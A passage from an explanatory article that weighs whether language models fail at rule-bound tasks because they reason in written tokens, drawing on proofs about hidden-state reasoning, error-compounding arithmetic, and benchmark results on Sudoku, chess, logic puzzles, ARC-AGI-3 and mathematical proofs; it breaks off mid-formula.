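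A model that writes a single path might go from A to B to D, reach a dead end and have to return to A before finding C, E and F. It could instead write down all the reachable points at each step, as in "B, C; then D, E; then F", but that takes more tokens as the network branches. Zhu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer needs only as many hidden-state steps as the greatest distance between two connected points. The best method they know of for written steps takes on the order of n² steps for n points. They have not proved that a faster written method is impossible, and they leave that question for future work.

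The construction also requires the hidden state to contain at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has entries, because each entry needs a direction perpendicular to all the others. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a trained network could store its information in fewer numbers.

Sudoku is harder because a model must also track which digits can go together. To find out what A can reach, it only has to track the set of points reached, not the path to each. In the four-by-four Sudoku from earlier, both blanks in the top row allow 2 or 3, but they cannot both be 2. Adding up the candidates for each cell loses that restriction. Each combination of digits could have its own direction in the hidden state, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. The proof therefore shows that a hidden state can search many paths at once on one kind of problem, but not that it can solve constraint puzzles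 this way.

### How small errors grow

When a model combines many possibilities in one vector, small inaccuracies can build up. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) argue in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* that choosing tokens protects a model against this. Suppose a model scores the digit 3 at 5.0 and the digit 2 at 4.0, and internal noise shifts each score by at most 0.3. The 3 still scores higher, so the next step receives the same token as it would without the noise.

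Zou and colleagues prove that noise too small to change any token choice cannot change the written answer, which is true almost by definition. Their proof also assumes that only the text passes between steps. In a real transformer, attention can read earlier hidden states, so noise in the lower layers could affect later steps even if the token stays the same. Choosing tokens removes small errors, but noise large enough to change the choice makes the model write a completely wrong digit, such as a 2 instead of a 3.

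A hidden-state model with no rounding passes the noise on to the next step. Zou and colleagues use a number L, the Lipschitz constant, to measure how much a step can magnify the noise. A single step can leave two hidden states at most L times as far apart as they were before. With L = 0.9, every step brings states closer together, and with L = 1.1, a step may increase the distance between them by up to 10%.

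If each step also adds fresh, independent noise, the squared error after M steps is on average at most

(1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²)

times the noise that one step adds. The formula is the sum 1 + L² + L⁴ + …, with one term for each step's noise and the oldest noise magnified the most. With 20 steps, the factor is about 5 for L = 0.9 and about 211 for L = 1.1. Since this is squared error, the typical distance from the correct state is the square root, or about 2.3 and 14.5 times the noise from one step.

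When L is below 1, the factor never exceeds 1/(1 − L²), however many steps the model takes. For L = 0.9, this limit is about 5.3. When L is exactly 1, the factor equals the number of steps. When L is above 1, the factor grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The theorem states this as the exact error, but the proof establishes only an upper limit. A model with L = 1.1 might magnify noise in some directions and shrink it in others, leaving its error well below that limit. The paper's proof that hidden states are good at exploring assumes that they settle down or stay within a bounded region. If they do, the error cannot grow indefinitely.

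A low L has a drawback, because a step that pulls all states together also blurs real differences, such as the one between a 2 and a 3. A better design would pull each state towards the nearest of several valid ones. Zhu and colleagues' construction builds something like this into the hidden states. After every step, it sets any component below a threshold to zero and makes the remaining ones equal, which removes small noise without choosing a token. Because the output jumps at the threshold, the step has no finite L, and Zou and colleagues' bound does not apply.

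Zou and colleagues also tested small models by adding random noise. The written-step model's accuracy stayed flat until the noise reached a certain level, then dropped sharply, while the hidden-state model's accuracy fell from the start. This fits the theory, but the test was uneven. Zou and colleagues added noise to the states that the hidden-state model passed to its next step, but in the written-step model they added it just before the model chose a token, where small disturbances could not reach the next step.

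They describe a trade-off between precision and exploration. If a model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.99, that token's score leads the runner-up's by at least 4.6, so it takes a lot of noise to change the choice. At 0.6, the guaranteed lead is only 0.4. The less certain model keeps more options open, but less noise can change its choice. The hidden-state model was less accurate than the model reasoning in words on grade-school arithmetic, but more accurate on a logic task with many distracting paths.

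### How checking changes the arithmetic of errors

LeCun's formula for errors in generated text treats each step as either right or wrong, rather than modeling small noise. If each step is 99% accurate and mistakes are never repaired, the formula gives a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance that 100 steps all succeed.

Now suppose that the system checks each step before going on, and that it catches and repairs 99% of the errors. Only one error in a hundred survives, so the chance of an uncorrected mistake falls from 1% to 0.01% per step. The chance of completing 100 steps correctly becomes 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. With an error rate of e and a share c of errors repaired, the general formula for n steps is

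P(correct) = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

A checker that repairs only half the errors raises the chance of success from 37% to about 61%, and one that repairs 90% raises it to about 90%. The chance of success still declines as the number of steps grows. Even with 99% of errors repaired, it falls to 37% after 10,000 steps, unless the system can also find old mistakes later.

How many errors a checker catches depends on the task. In formal proof, a program can verify each line as soon as it appears. In the four-by-four Sudoku, a checker that looked only for broken rules would have accepted the wrong 3, and fixing the mistake would have meant going back several moves. A model that checks its own work may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

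This arithmetic applies to any medium, but the medium can affect how often steps go wrong, how many errors the system repairs and how many steps it needs. Hidden states can reduce the number of steps, as Xu and Sato show, while written steps are easier for an outside program to check. Only measurements on real models can show which effect is larger.

### Whether training finds these solutions

Most of these theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but training adjusts parameters in small steps and may never reach the suitable ones. Merrill and Sabharwal did not analyse what transformers can learn, and Kolaitis and Sengupta call linking such theorems to trained models a central challenge for the field. Li and colleagues' successful models had help from correct working, which the researchers supplied for every training problem.

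The theorems are also about inputs that grow without limit. Ordinary Sudoku puzzles always have 81 cells, so no theorem of this kind rules out a large enough fixed-depth network solving all of them in one pass. The theorems also don't give the input size at which a particular commercial model will start to fail.

Evidence from trained models conflicts on whether they search in parallel in their hidden states. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on logic puzzles about which category something belongs to, which amount to following links in a network. They used a method called Coconut, which feeds the final hidden state back in as the next input. The model solved nearly all the puzzles, and its hidden states overlapped most with the points it could reach, much as the proof describes. It was trained on only one correct path per puzzle, so it learned to represent the alternatives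 without direct instruction.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested whether models that reason in hidden states need their hidden steps. They trained larger models with Coconut and a related method called CODI, then cut the hidden steps short and made the models answer. On two sets of logic puzzles, including the set that Zhu and colleagues took their puzzles from, the models almost always gave the same answer with no hidden steps. The researchers also used the same data to train models that answer immediately, and the advantage of hidden-state reasoning over these models almost disappeared.

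This shows that a high score on these puzzles is poor evidence of parallel search in the hidden steps. It doesn't refute the two-layer result, since a deeper model may be able to do the whole search while it reads the puzzle.

Training a model to reason in hidden states can also fail. Coconut normally begins with written steps and replaces them with hidden ones in stages. Zou and colleagues report that without this schedule, accuracy on one set of yes-or-no logic questions fell from 99.8% to 52.4%, close to guessing. In this case the model needed written reasoning to learn the solution, even though hidden states may be able to represent it.

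Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, looked for intermediate results in a model's hidden states. They trained a small CODI model to multiply a running total by each new number, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. They could read the intermediate totals from the hidden states when the calculation had two or three steps, but usually found only the last one or two totals when it had four or more.

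The results depended on the choice of 50. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible values, so much of what happened earlier no longer affects the answer. With a prime number in place of 50, multiplying by anything except zero loses no information, so the model has to keep track of the whole history. Accuracy fell in those cases, and the intermediate totals became hard or impossible to find. Liang and Pan saw the same change in a second task, where they directly controlled how many steps lost information. Shuffling cups never loses information, so it is the type of task on which the model's hidden steps failed.

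## How deployed models have scored on puzzles, games and proofs

In 2025, language models failed most tests of strict rule-following. By the end of 2026, they passed many of them, including some where critics had blamed the failures on the architecture. These results show what the models can do, but they are weaker evidence about whether reasoning in natural language caused the failures, because testers rarely changed the medium of reasoning while keeping everything else the same.

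### The puzzles of 2025

In May 2025, Sakana AI released Sudoku-Bench, a set of 100 Sudokus with extra or altered rules. The best model solved under 15% of them. Puzzles like these often depend on spotting one unusual deduction, so the score measured ingenuity as well as the ability to follow rules.

A month later, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made any size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small stacks but almost none of about ten disks or more. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, although they had not reached their token limit. Giving the models a procedure for solving the puzzle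 did not help much.

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, by Alex Lawsen, who credited Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. It argued, among other objections, that the models reached their output limits. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves. At ten tokens a move, the answer would fill about 330,000 tokens, and the models could write roughly 64,000. This explains the failures on the tallest stacks. However, ten disks take only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, and Apple's researchers reported that one model typically made its first mistake there after about 100 moves, well within the output limit.

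The other objection concerned a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat without leaving certain combinations together. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Apple had counted the models' answers to those versions as failures. Lawsen later said the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but this objection was correct. The unsolvable versions don't account for all the failures, because the models also failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

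The results on the two puzzles are hard to reconcile with a theory based on compounding errors. A model that could make about 100 correct moves with the disks went wrong after about four in the river puzzle. Apple's researchers suggested that the models had seen few river crossings of that size in training. Lawsen's reply also reported that models could write a short program to print the moves for 15 disks. This changed the task as well as the medium, since stating a procedure is much less work than carrying out all 32,767 moves.

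### Illegal moves in chess

Models failed in similar ways at chess. *LLM Chess* (2025) tested more than 50 models and found that only the strongest reasoning models consistently beat an opponent that moved at random, even though the models could ask for a list of legal moves. OpenAI's o3, at a low reasoning setting, earned an Elo rating of 758, while a keen club player might have 1,500.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests the choice of a single move in 100 positions, each with one best move. The positions are computer-generated, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. When Epoch released the test in December 2025, the top model scored below 40%. Five experienced human players each tried a somewhat harder sample of 20 positions and scored between 40% and 75%.

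These results could reflect poor strategy, a poor grasp of the rules, or both. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, counted illegal moves in three sets of 500 positions. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. A program created the less familiar ones by playing ten random legal moves for each side from the start, and the strange ones by placing pieces on the board at random. The models received every position in the same one-line text notation. The table gives the share of illegal answers from two recent models at their lowest reasoning settings.

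| Model | Familiar | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The rules and notation were identical in all three sets, so neither can explain the rise by itself. Lack of practice is a better explanation, although scattered positions also differ from ordinary ones in other ways, such as which pieces are under attack. Illegal moves here include malformed answers, which contain no usable chess move. These made up 14.4% of Claude Opus's answers and nearly half of its illegal moves.

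More reasoning reduced the errors. Pleiss and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal and with moderate reasoning and measured how many centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) each move lost compared with best play. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000. On the scattered positions, moderate reasoning cut the average loss from about 850 to 299, with the model using about 17,000 tokens per move. Moderate reasoning also led to fewer illegal moves in all three sets.

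Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless argue that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because the percentage improvement was smallest on the scattered positions and each token improved play less there. But the improvement in centipawns was largest on those positions, where memory should help least. Either way, reasoning in text made the model follow the rules more often, which is the opposite of what the language hypothesis predicts.

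Training also helped language models play chess. In *ChessArena* (2026), 13 language models played more than 800 games, and none could beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates a human amateur. The researchers then trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on chess, and it came close to much larger reasoning models while still using tokens.

*ChessBench* (2026) reaches a harsher verdict, but this July report deserves caution because the chatbot Claude wrote it. It attributes the models' poor chess to their failure to track the board accurately. Its main evidence is that giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. If tracking the board were the only problem, the list should have eliminated illegal moves, but the model still chose a move that was not on the list 27% of the time. It must have had some other difficulty, perhaps with the format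 or the instructions.

The tests also caused some failures. An outside audit of Epoch AI's puzzles in October 2026 found that several versions of Claude often used up their tokens without submitting a move. Epoch changed the test so that a model that stops early gets a prompt to continue, and one that runs out of tokens must answer at once. Epoch has withdrawn the old scores because they are not exactly comparable with the new ones.

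### Pencil puzzles, with and without a checker

Waugh's *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tests language models on 300 logic puzzles, 15 each of 20 kinds, including Sudoku. In Norinori, another of the kinds, the player shades cells so that each shaded cell touches exactly one other and each marked region contains exactly two. The puzzles come from a Japanese website whose members share puzzles but rarely publish solutions, so the models probably had not seen the answers. A conventional solver confirmed that each puzzle has exactly one solution.

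The test had two modes. In the direct mode, a model received the puzzle and returned a complete list of moves in one reply. In the interactive mode, it could make moves, start again, and run a program that checked the board and reported which rule had been broken and where. The table gives GPT-5.2's results at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

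| Reasoning effort | Direct, 300 puzzles | Interactive, 30 puzzles unless stated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33% | 0% |
| Low | 2.3% | 10.0% |
| Medium | 9.3% | 23.3% |
| High | 20.7% | 36.7% |
| Maximum | 27.0% | 56.0% (84 puzzles) |

In the direct column, the same model went from solving one puzzle to solving 81 without outside help. This is strong evidence that many of its failures came from too little computation. It doesn't establish that words are a good medium for reasoning, because another kind of reasoning might have gained more from the extra computation.

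The 27.0% score also understates the model's accuracy when it returned an answer, which was about 42%. At maximum effort, 35% of requests failed after one to four hours without returning anything. Waugh suspects that a time limit on the company's servers caused these failures.

Waugh measured the effect of the checker by comparing direct and interactive solving on the same 84 puzzles. GPT-5.2 at maximum effort solved 20.2% of them directly and 56.0% interactively. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning gained much less, rising from 28.6% to 33.3%. Without extended reasoning, it solved 0.3% of the full set directly, but 30.0% of a 30-puzzle subset when it could check its moves.

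The models still had to solve the puzzles themselves. The checker could miss a mistake that had not yet broken a rule, like the wrong 3 in the four-by-four Sudoku, and the models had to work out how far back to go. *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (2026), from Waugh's company Approximate Labs, describes an attempt in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 restarted 62 times before it solved a puzzle. Half of all interactive attempts took at least 29 turns, and the longest took 1,221. So these models can abandon earlier decisions, contrary to the claim that each decision locks them in, though they did so more successfully when a program told them that something was wrong.

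The benchmark also gives a rough test of LeCun's formula. If every move carried the same risk of an uncorrected error, puzzles that take more moves should be much harder. But the number of moves explained only about 9% of the variation in how often models solved a puzzle. About 39% was explained by how much a computer could compress the list of moves, which measures how repetitive the solution is. Waugh takes this to mean that models do best when a solution has patterns they can extend. A constant error rate per move describes these results poorly, but that doesn't refute the formula, because some moves are harder than others.

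Waugh ran each test only once, did not try to improve the instructions, and had no human scores for comparison. In March 2026, about half of the puzzles were still unsolved by any model, and no model had solved more than one in three of the ordinary Sudokus.

A 12 November 2026 snapshot of the results lists Claude Fable 5 at 97.6%. That score almost certainly comes from the interactive mode, because solving 82 of the 84 puzzles in the larger interactive set gives 97.6%, while no whole number of puzzles out of 300 does. It should therefore be compared with GPT-5.2's 56.0%, not its 27.0%, and it is not evidence that Fable 5 could solve the puzzles without a checker. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's safeguards diverted some test requests for Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Logic puzzles seem unlikely to trigger safeguards, and if any did, the older model's answers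 would probably have lowered the score.

### From zero to two-thirds on very hard Sudokus

Companies that promote hidden-state solvers often cite language models' scores of zero on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of 422,786 very hard puzzles. Those scores were still accurate in April 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 each tried 200 of the puzzles zero-shot, with no training or worked examples for the task, and solved none.

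Six months later, three newer models each tried 50 puzzles. They received each grid as nine lines of digits and had to return only the completed grid. Each model ran at a high reasoning setting, with limits of 100,000 tokens and one hour.

| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 54% | 68% | 44% |
| Average tokens per puzzle | 50,794 | 28,336 | 18,797 |
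| Average cost per puzzle | $1.02 | $1.42 | $0.19 |
| Ran out of tokens or ended in a provider error | 14 | 6 | 11 |
| Answers that broke a Sudoku rule | 3 | 4 | 12 |

The test had only 50 puzzles, so the order of the three models could be partly luck, but the improvement since April is too large to explain that way. Claude Opus 5.5 hit the token limit on all 14 puzzles it left unanswered. It solved 27 of the other 36, or 75%. Counting only the puzzles they answered, GPT-6 Astra solved 77% and GPT-6.1 Sol 56%. Unanswered puzzles are probably harder than average, so these percentages overstate the models' ability, but they show that limits on time and length accounted for a good part of the remaining failures.

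A finished grid has 81 digits, so nearly all of the 19,000 to 51,000 tokens per puzzle must have been reasoning. Models that still generate their reasoning token by token now solve about half of a very hard set, although Logical Intelligence predicted that more computation would not help. At a dollar per puzzle, they are still expensive for a task that a conventional solver does almost instantly. Small networks built for these puzzles solve nearly all of them.

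Qwen3.5-0.8B, a much smaller language model, was trained on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles paired with their solutions but no working. It then had to write all 81 digits without any intermediate steps, and it solved none of 256 test puzzles. On versions of the same puzzles with a single blank cell, a copy trained for that case was right 98.6% of the time. Accuracy was 55.9% with 16 blanks and 8.7% with 32. The model wrote only digits, so verbal reasoning cannot have caused the failures. The pattern fits the mathematical results on answering without intermediate steps, although training on more puzzles might have raised the scores.

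The October models were also tested on two other kinds of puzzle. One was a Sudoku variant with a snowflake-shaped board and the digits 1 to 6. Two of the models solved all 50 puzzles and the third solved 96%, using only a few thousand tokens each. These puzzles need fewer guesses than Sudoku-Extreme, and the instructions listed which cells must differ from each other, so the models did not have to work that out from the layout.

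When models had to draw the shortest path through mazes of 30 by 30 cells, the best score was 26%. Each model drew a valid but overlong path in 14 to 21 of the 50 mazes. In another 16 to 18, it returned a malformed grid, almost always because one row had 29 characters instead of 30. A model that drops a character while copying a row may still have found the right path. Such errors come from how models read and write grids, but in a table of scores they are indistinguishable from failures to reason.

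### Games that come without instructions

All these tests give the model the rules at the start. The video game Baba Is You puts them on the board as blocks of words, such as "Wall is stop", and the player changes the rules by pushing the blocks around. *Baba Is AI* (Cloos and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 1.5 on a simplified form of the game. All three did badly when winning required them to combine or break rules in new ways. They predate reasoning models, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

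ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of 135 small games without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trial and error. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, based on 160 recordings of the two models, reports that they often identified what an action did, such as rotating an object, without working out what it was for. They also treated new games as familiar ones like Tetris or Breakout, and sometimes won a level by luck and then applied a wrong theory of the game to the next one.

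Such errors are mistaken beliefs about the game. A system could hold the same beliefs in its hidden states, and the recordings give no evidence that this would make the errors less likely.

Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8%, according to The Decoder, until 24 July, when ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% for that model. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% under different conditions. The November entries in ARC Prize's *Results* list GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

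The two scores for GPT-6 Astra differ because of what the model could keep between moves. Under the standard conditions, it kept only the notes it wrote. In the alternative set-up, it also kept what ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls "opaque reasoning state", and software condensed the history when it grew too long.

| Reasoning effort | Visible notes only | Reasoning kept between moves |
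|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The same model closed most of the earlier gap, at every level of effort, when it did not have to condense its thinking into notes, which shows that the gap came largely from lost work. This is not clear evidence for hidden-state reasoning, because ARC Prize cannot see what the opaque state contains. It may be only the text of the model's earlier reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to customers. In that case, the experiment compared a short written record with a long one.

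GPT-6 Astra wrote its notes in a compact notation that it made up for each game, rather than in sentences. For example, it recorded a planned sequence of moves as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". The Decoder describes similar behaviour in Claude Opus 5, which turned tasks into algebra. This is roughly what one would expect if ordinary sentences are an inefficient way to represent such problems. However, the model still writes the notation one token at a time, and nobody tested whether the same model would play worse with notes in plain English.

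Not all language models score high. In the same list of results, Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, scored 2.82%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%, and Mercury 3 scored 0.17%. Mercury's maker, Inception, is known for language models that refine a whole draft at once instead of writing it from left to right. That design should help if language models fail because they cannot revise what they have written. Mercury's low score is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the models also differ in size and training, but the ability to revise a draft was clearly not enough for a high score.

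### Proofs of open problems

Results in mathematics are the strongest evidence against a general claim that language models cannot follow strict rules, because one false step can invalidate an entire proof. In its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with known answers. Models have also proved previously unproved results.

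On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The problem had been open since the late 1970s and concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern, and the permanent has a plus sign wherever the determinant has a minus. Fast methods exist for the determinant. The theorem establishes that any method for computing the permanent of tables of every size using only additions and multiplications needs a number of operations that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

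Under LeCun's formula, long proofs would almost never succeed, so models that write them must either make very few mistakes or correct the ones they make. A proof checker can help by rejecting bad attempts, so a finished proof doesn't show how many errors the model made before completing it.

Published proofs are also selected for success. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt, so it made headway on roughly one in eleven, a very high rate for open problems. But a single sign error can invalidate a proof, and Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of one.

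Many of these results came from internal models, and the laboratories do not disclose everything these models do to reach an answer. A model could run the same layers repeatedly, as GPT-6 Astra was rumoured to do, and still write thousands of tokens of reasoning. Its proofs would show that a model can write out its steps in tokens and do mathematics reliably, but outsiders could not tell how much the written reasoning had contributed.

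## Experiments that turn written reasoning on and off

In the simplest experiment on written reasoning, a model answers the same questions twice, once immediately and once after writing out its steps. If putting steps into words causes errors on rule-bound tasks, the model should do worse on them when it writes. In most such experiments it does better, often by a wide margin. The largest exceptions come from tasks in which the model has to infer an unstated pattern.

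### What the switch changes

Early studies changed only the prompt, asking the model either to think step by step or to answer immediately. Many newer models have a built-in thinking mode that can be turned on or off without changing the model's parameters. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compared the two settings in three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B. Some studies instead compare a reasoning model with a separate, ordinary model, which is weaker evidence because the two models also differ in training.

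A model that answers immediately still computes in its hidden states. Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, measured how much 18 models could work out this way. For example, an item might tell the model to do an unrelated task in German if 4 + 7 was more than 2 + 5, and in English if it was less. The model gave its answer through the language of its reply, so it could not write out steps first. GPT-4.5 chose correctly on about 75% of 4,000 items, and most small models did far worse. English was never the correct language, so a model could also fail by defaulting to English. When the researchers reversed the items to make English correct, the average score was 86.5%, and a default to English would help explain that result.

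Models sometimes write out their reasoning even with thinking turned off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found this in the six models it tested, more often on open-ended questions than on true-or-false ones. This makes runs with thinking on and off more alike, so comparing them may understate both the benefit and the harm of written reasoning.

A more basic problem is that stopping a model from writing out its reasoning also reduces its computation, because the model runs a forward pass for each token it writes. If a model does better when it writes, the extra passes could account for the whole improvement.

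### Where written steps help most

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gathered 1,218 comparisons of accuracy with and without written reasoning steps, drawn from 110 papers. On average, written steps raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as tracking objects or finding shortest paths, by 12.3 points in mathematics and by 6.9 points in logic. In all other categories together, accuracy was 56.1% without written steps and 56.8% with them.

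They also tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions and found the same pattern. On grade-school word problems, one gain from written reasoning reached 66.9 points. On an exam covering many school and university subjects, up to 95% of the improvement came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

The language hypothesis predicts that written reasoning will do the most harm on tasks with the strictest rules. These results are close to the reverse, since written reasoning helped most on those tasks.

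Sprague and colleagues then separated planning from execution. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, which was a short program for arithmetic and a set of logical formulas for logic. The models either answered straight from the plan or worked through it in writing first. For many models and datasets, the plan alone produced only a small part of the gain over answering immediately. Writing mainly helped the models carry out the steps and keep track of the results, which is much of what a Sudoku or a proof requires. Running the plan with a conventional program usually worked even better than having the model write out the steps.

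Sprague and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would use equal computation with and without written reasoning, perhaps by taking a vote across several prompts for the immediate answers. The models they tested are also old now, although GPT-5.2 scores higher on puzzles at higher reasoning effort, which is consistent with their results.

### Learning a pattern from examples

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used findings from psychology to look for tasks where written reasoning does harm. They gave language models versions of six kinds of task that people do worse on when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words.

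One task used artificial grammars. Each grammar is a small network of points joined by lettered arrows, and any path from the start to the finish spells a valid string. The model saw 15 valid strings and had to judge whether a new one followed the same rules. Half of the new strings did, and the rest had one wrong letter. The test had 4,400 questions from 100 grammars, and guessing would get 50% right.

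| Model | Immediate answer | Written steps first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's small gain could be chance, but the other four models clearly lost accuracy. Liu and colleagues report a larger drop of 36.3 points in their abstract, but it compares two different models. On 440 of the questions, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% without written steps. The difference in training probably explains little of that gap, because GPT-4o's score fell to 62.5% on a 440-question subset when it wrote out steps.

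More elaborate written reasoning barely helped. When GPT-4o wrote five separate lines of reasoning for each question and voted on the best, its score rose from 62.5% to 64.6%.

Liu and colleagues argue that language expresses broad, simple patterns easily but is poorly suited to complicated grammars, fine visual detail and arbitrary exceptions. Their face-recognition task fits this explanation well. The model had to find a person's photograph among five faces that all matched the same description of features such as age, hair and eye colour, so describing those features could not identify the right one. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2% when it reasoned in words. This is good evidence that putting something into words can lose information, but a Sudoku grid has no fine visual detail that words would leave out.

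### How a plausible theory displaces the right answer

Another of Liu and colleagues' tasks shows how the harm can arise. The model had to learn which of two categories each of ten vehicles belonged to. It read a description of one vehicle at a time, guessed the category, and then received the correct answer. It went through the ten vehicles repeatedly, in a new order each time, until it got them all right in one pass or had made 15 passes. Each description also included three irrelevant details, such as the number of doors.

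| Licence plate | Clue | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A23BCD | Drives on glaciers | A |
| B34EFG | Made in Norway | A |
| C45HIJ | Used in mountain climbing | A |
| D56KLM | Drives in jungles | A |
| E67NOP | Has treads | A |
| F78QRS | Heavily insulated | B |
| G89TUV | Made in Africa | B |
| H90WXY | Has wheels | B |
| J12ZAB | Lightly insulated | B |
| K23CDE | Used on safaris | B |

An obvious theory is that A means cold climates and B means warm ones. This theory is correct for eight vehicles but wrong for the jungle vehicle and the heavily insulated one. Looking up the licence plate always works after the first pass, because the text in front of the model already contains the correct category for every plate. When D56KLM appears again, the model only has to find its earlier entry. If it first writes that jungles are hot and that warm-climate vehicles belong in B, it will misclassify the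 jungle vehicle on every pass.

GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes when it answered immediately and 12.5 when it reasoned in writing before each guess. The average rose from 2.3 to 6.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 2.4 to 5.5 for Claude 3 Opus. With written reasoning, GPT-4o levelled off at about eight vehicles out of ten, the score it would get by applying the climate theory. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning made the model rely on the general rule and neglect the earlier answers.

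The correct method can be expressed in ordinary English, as in "D56KLM was in category A last time." The model went wrong because it used a different method.

### Hidden rules in chess and card games

*Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could infer the rules of altered games, based on chess, Texas Hold'em, dice and blackjack, from a record of play. Some rules were familiar, such as a chess piece that moves diagonally. Others were invented, such as a piece that moves in a straight line and then shifts one square diagonally. The model had to state each rule, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer matched the real one. Human judges agreed with GPT-4o on all 100 answers they checked.

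Nearly every model inferred the familiar rules. On the invented ones, the reasoning models did worse than the ordinary models, and Jin and colleagues concluded that reasoning can make models worse at inferring rules. Their follow-up test makes that conclusion less certain. The table shows their results, averaged over the six invented chess rules.

| Model and condition | Invented rules inferred |
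|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o, asked to think step by step | 41.6% |
| o3, a reasoning model | 17.1% |
| o3, with all three of the researchers' remedies | 50.0% |

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made almost no difference. The large gap is between GPT-4o and o3, which differ in training and in many other ways. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a simple prompt does not reproduce the failures they saw in reasoning models. The result shows that o3 was bad at this task, but not that writing out steps would make a given model worse at it.

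The model's written reasoning shows what went wrong. In one game, a piece could move any number of squares in a straight line and then had to shift exactly two squares vertically. It went from b1 to i3, moving seven squares across to i1 and then two up. The model calculated the direct distance, √(7² + 2²) ≈ 7.28, and decided that the piece could reach any square within a distance of about 8. But it had already noted other moves with differences of 2 and 8 and of 2 and 11, and the 2-and-11 move covers a distance of about 11.2, which breaks the proposed rule. All three moves included a difference of 2, which was the clue to the actual rule.

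Jin and colleagues call this error "math overuse". It accounted for between 40% and 61% of failures in every combination of game and model that they analysed. To explain how such errors spread, they treat each reasoning step as an attempt to move closer to the right answer:

e_new = (1 − γα)e_old − γε

The error e is the distance from the correct answer, α measures how well the step addresses the right question, γ is how much the model revises its answer, and ε is random error. If α is negative, the step addresses a misleading question and tends to move the model further from the correct answer. Like LeCun's formula, the equation applies to steps in any medium.

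The researchers also present a proof that there is always a best number of steps, after which more reasoning makes the answer worse. The proof is wrong. When α and γ stay the same from step to step, their formula for the average squared error after N steps simplifies to

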